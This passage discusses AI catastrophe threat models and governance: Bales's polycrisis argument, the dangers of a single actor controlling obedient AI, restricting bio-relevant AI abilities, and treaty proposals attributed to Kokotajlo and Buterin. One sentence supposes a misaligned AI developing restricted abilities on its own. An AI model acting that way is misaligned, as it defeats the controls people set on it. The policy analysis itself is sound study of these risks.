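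Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, examines a future in which humans stay in charge, no single power dominates, and no AI has limitless ambitions. He argues that a catastrophe is still plausible, because harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and the spread of biological weapons could make one another worse. A cyberattack on hospitals, for example, would do far more damage during an epidemic. This is a reason to doubt that dispersing power is enough to make the world safe. But Bales sets aside the ways AI might help defenders, so he does not show that such a future is likely to end badly.

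Concentrated power has its own dangers even if AIs are obedient. A company or government that controlled the only advanced AI could keep it from terrorists, but could also use it to rule without opposition. Bales counts a permanent and oppressive dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction.

Governments could restrict only the few AI abilities that contribute most to biological weapons, and spread the tools that detect and contain disease as widely as possible. Dual-use research makes it hard to decide which abilities to restrict, but even a rough division would preserve much of the balance of power that Buterin wants, since most uses of AI have nothing to do with pathogens. The restrictions would be less effective against a misaligned AI, which might develop the restricted abilities itself.

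Kokotajlo wants countries to regulate advanced AI together. He compares this to the UN Security Council, which he considers much less dangerous than a single ruler. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that China and the United States can each veto the Council's decisions and are racing each other to build advanced AI. Buterin's preferred way to slow AI development is a treaty on the most advanced hardware, which would also need both countries' support. He expects military organisations to push hard for exemptions and warns that granting them could increase the risk.
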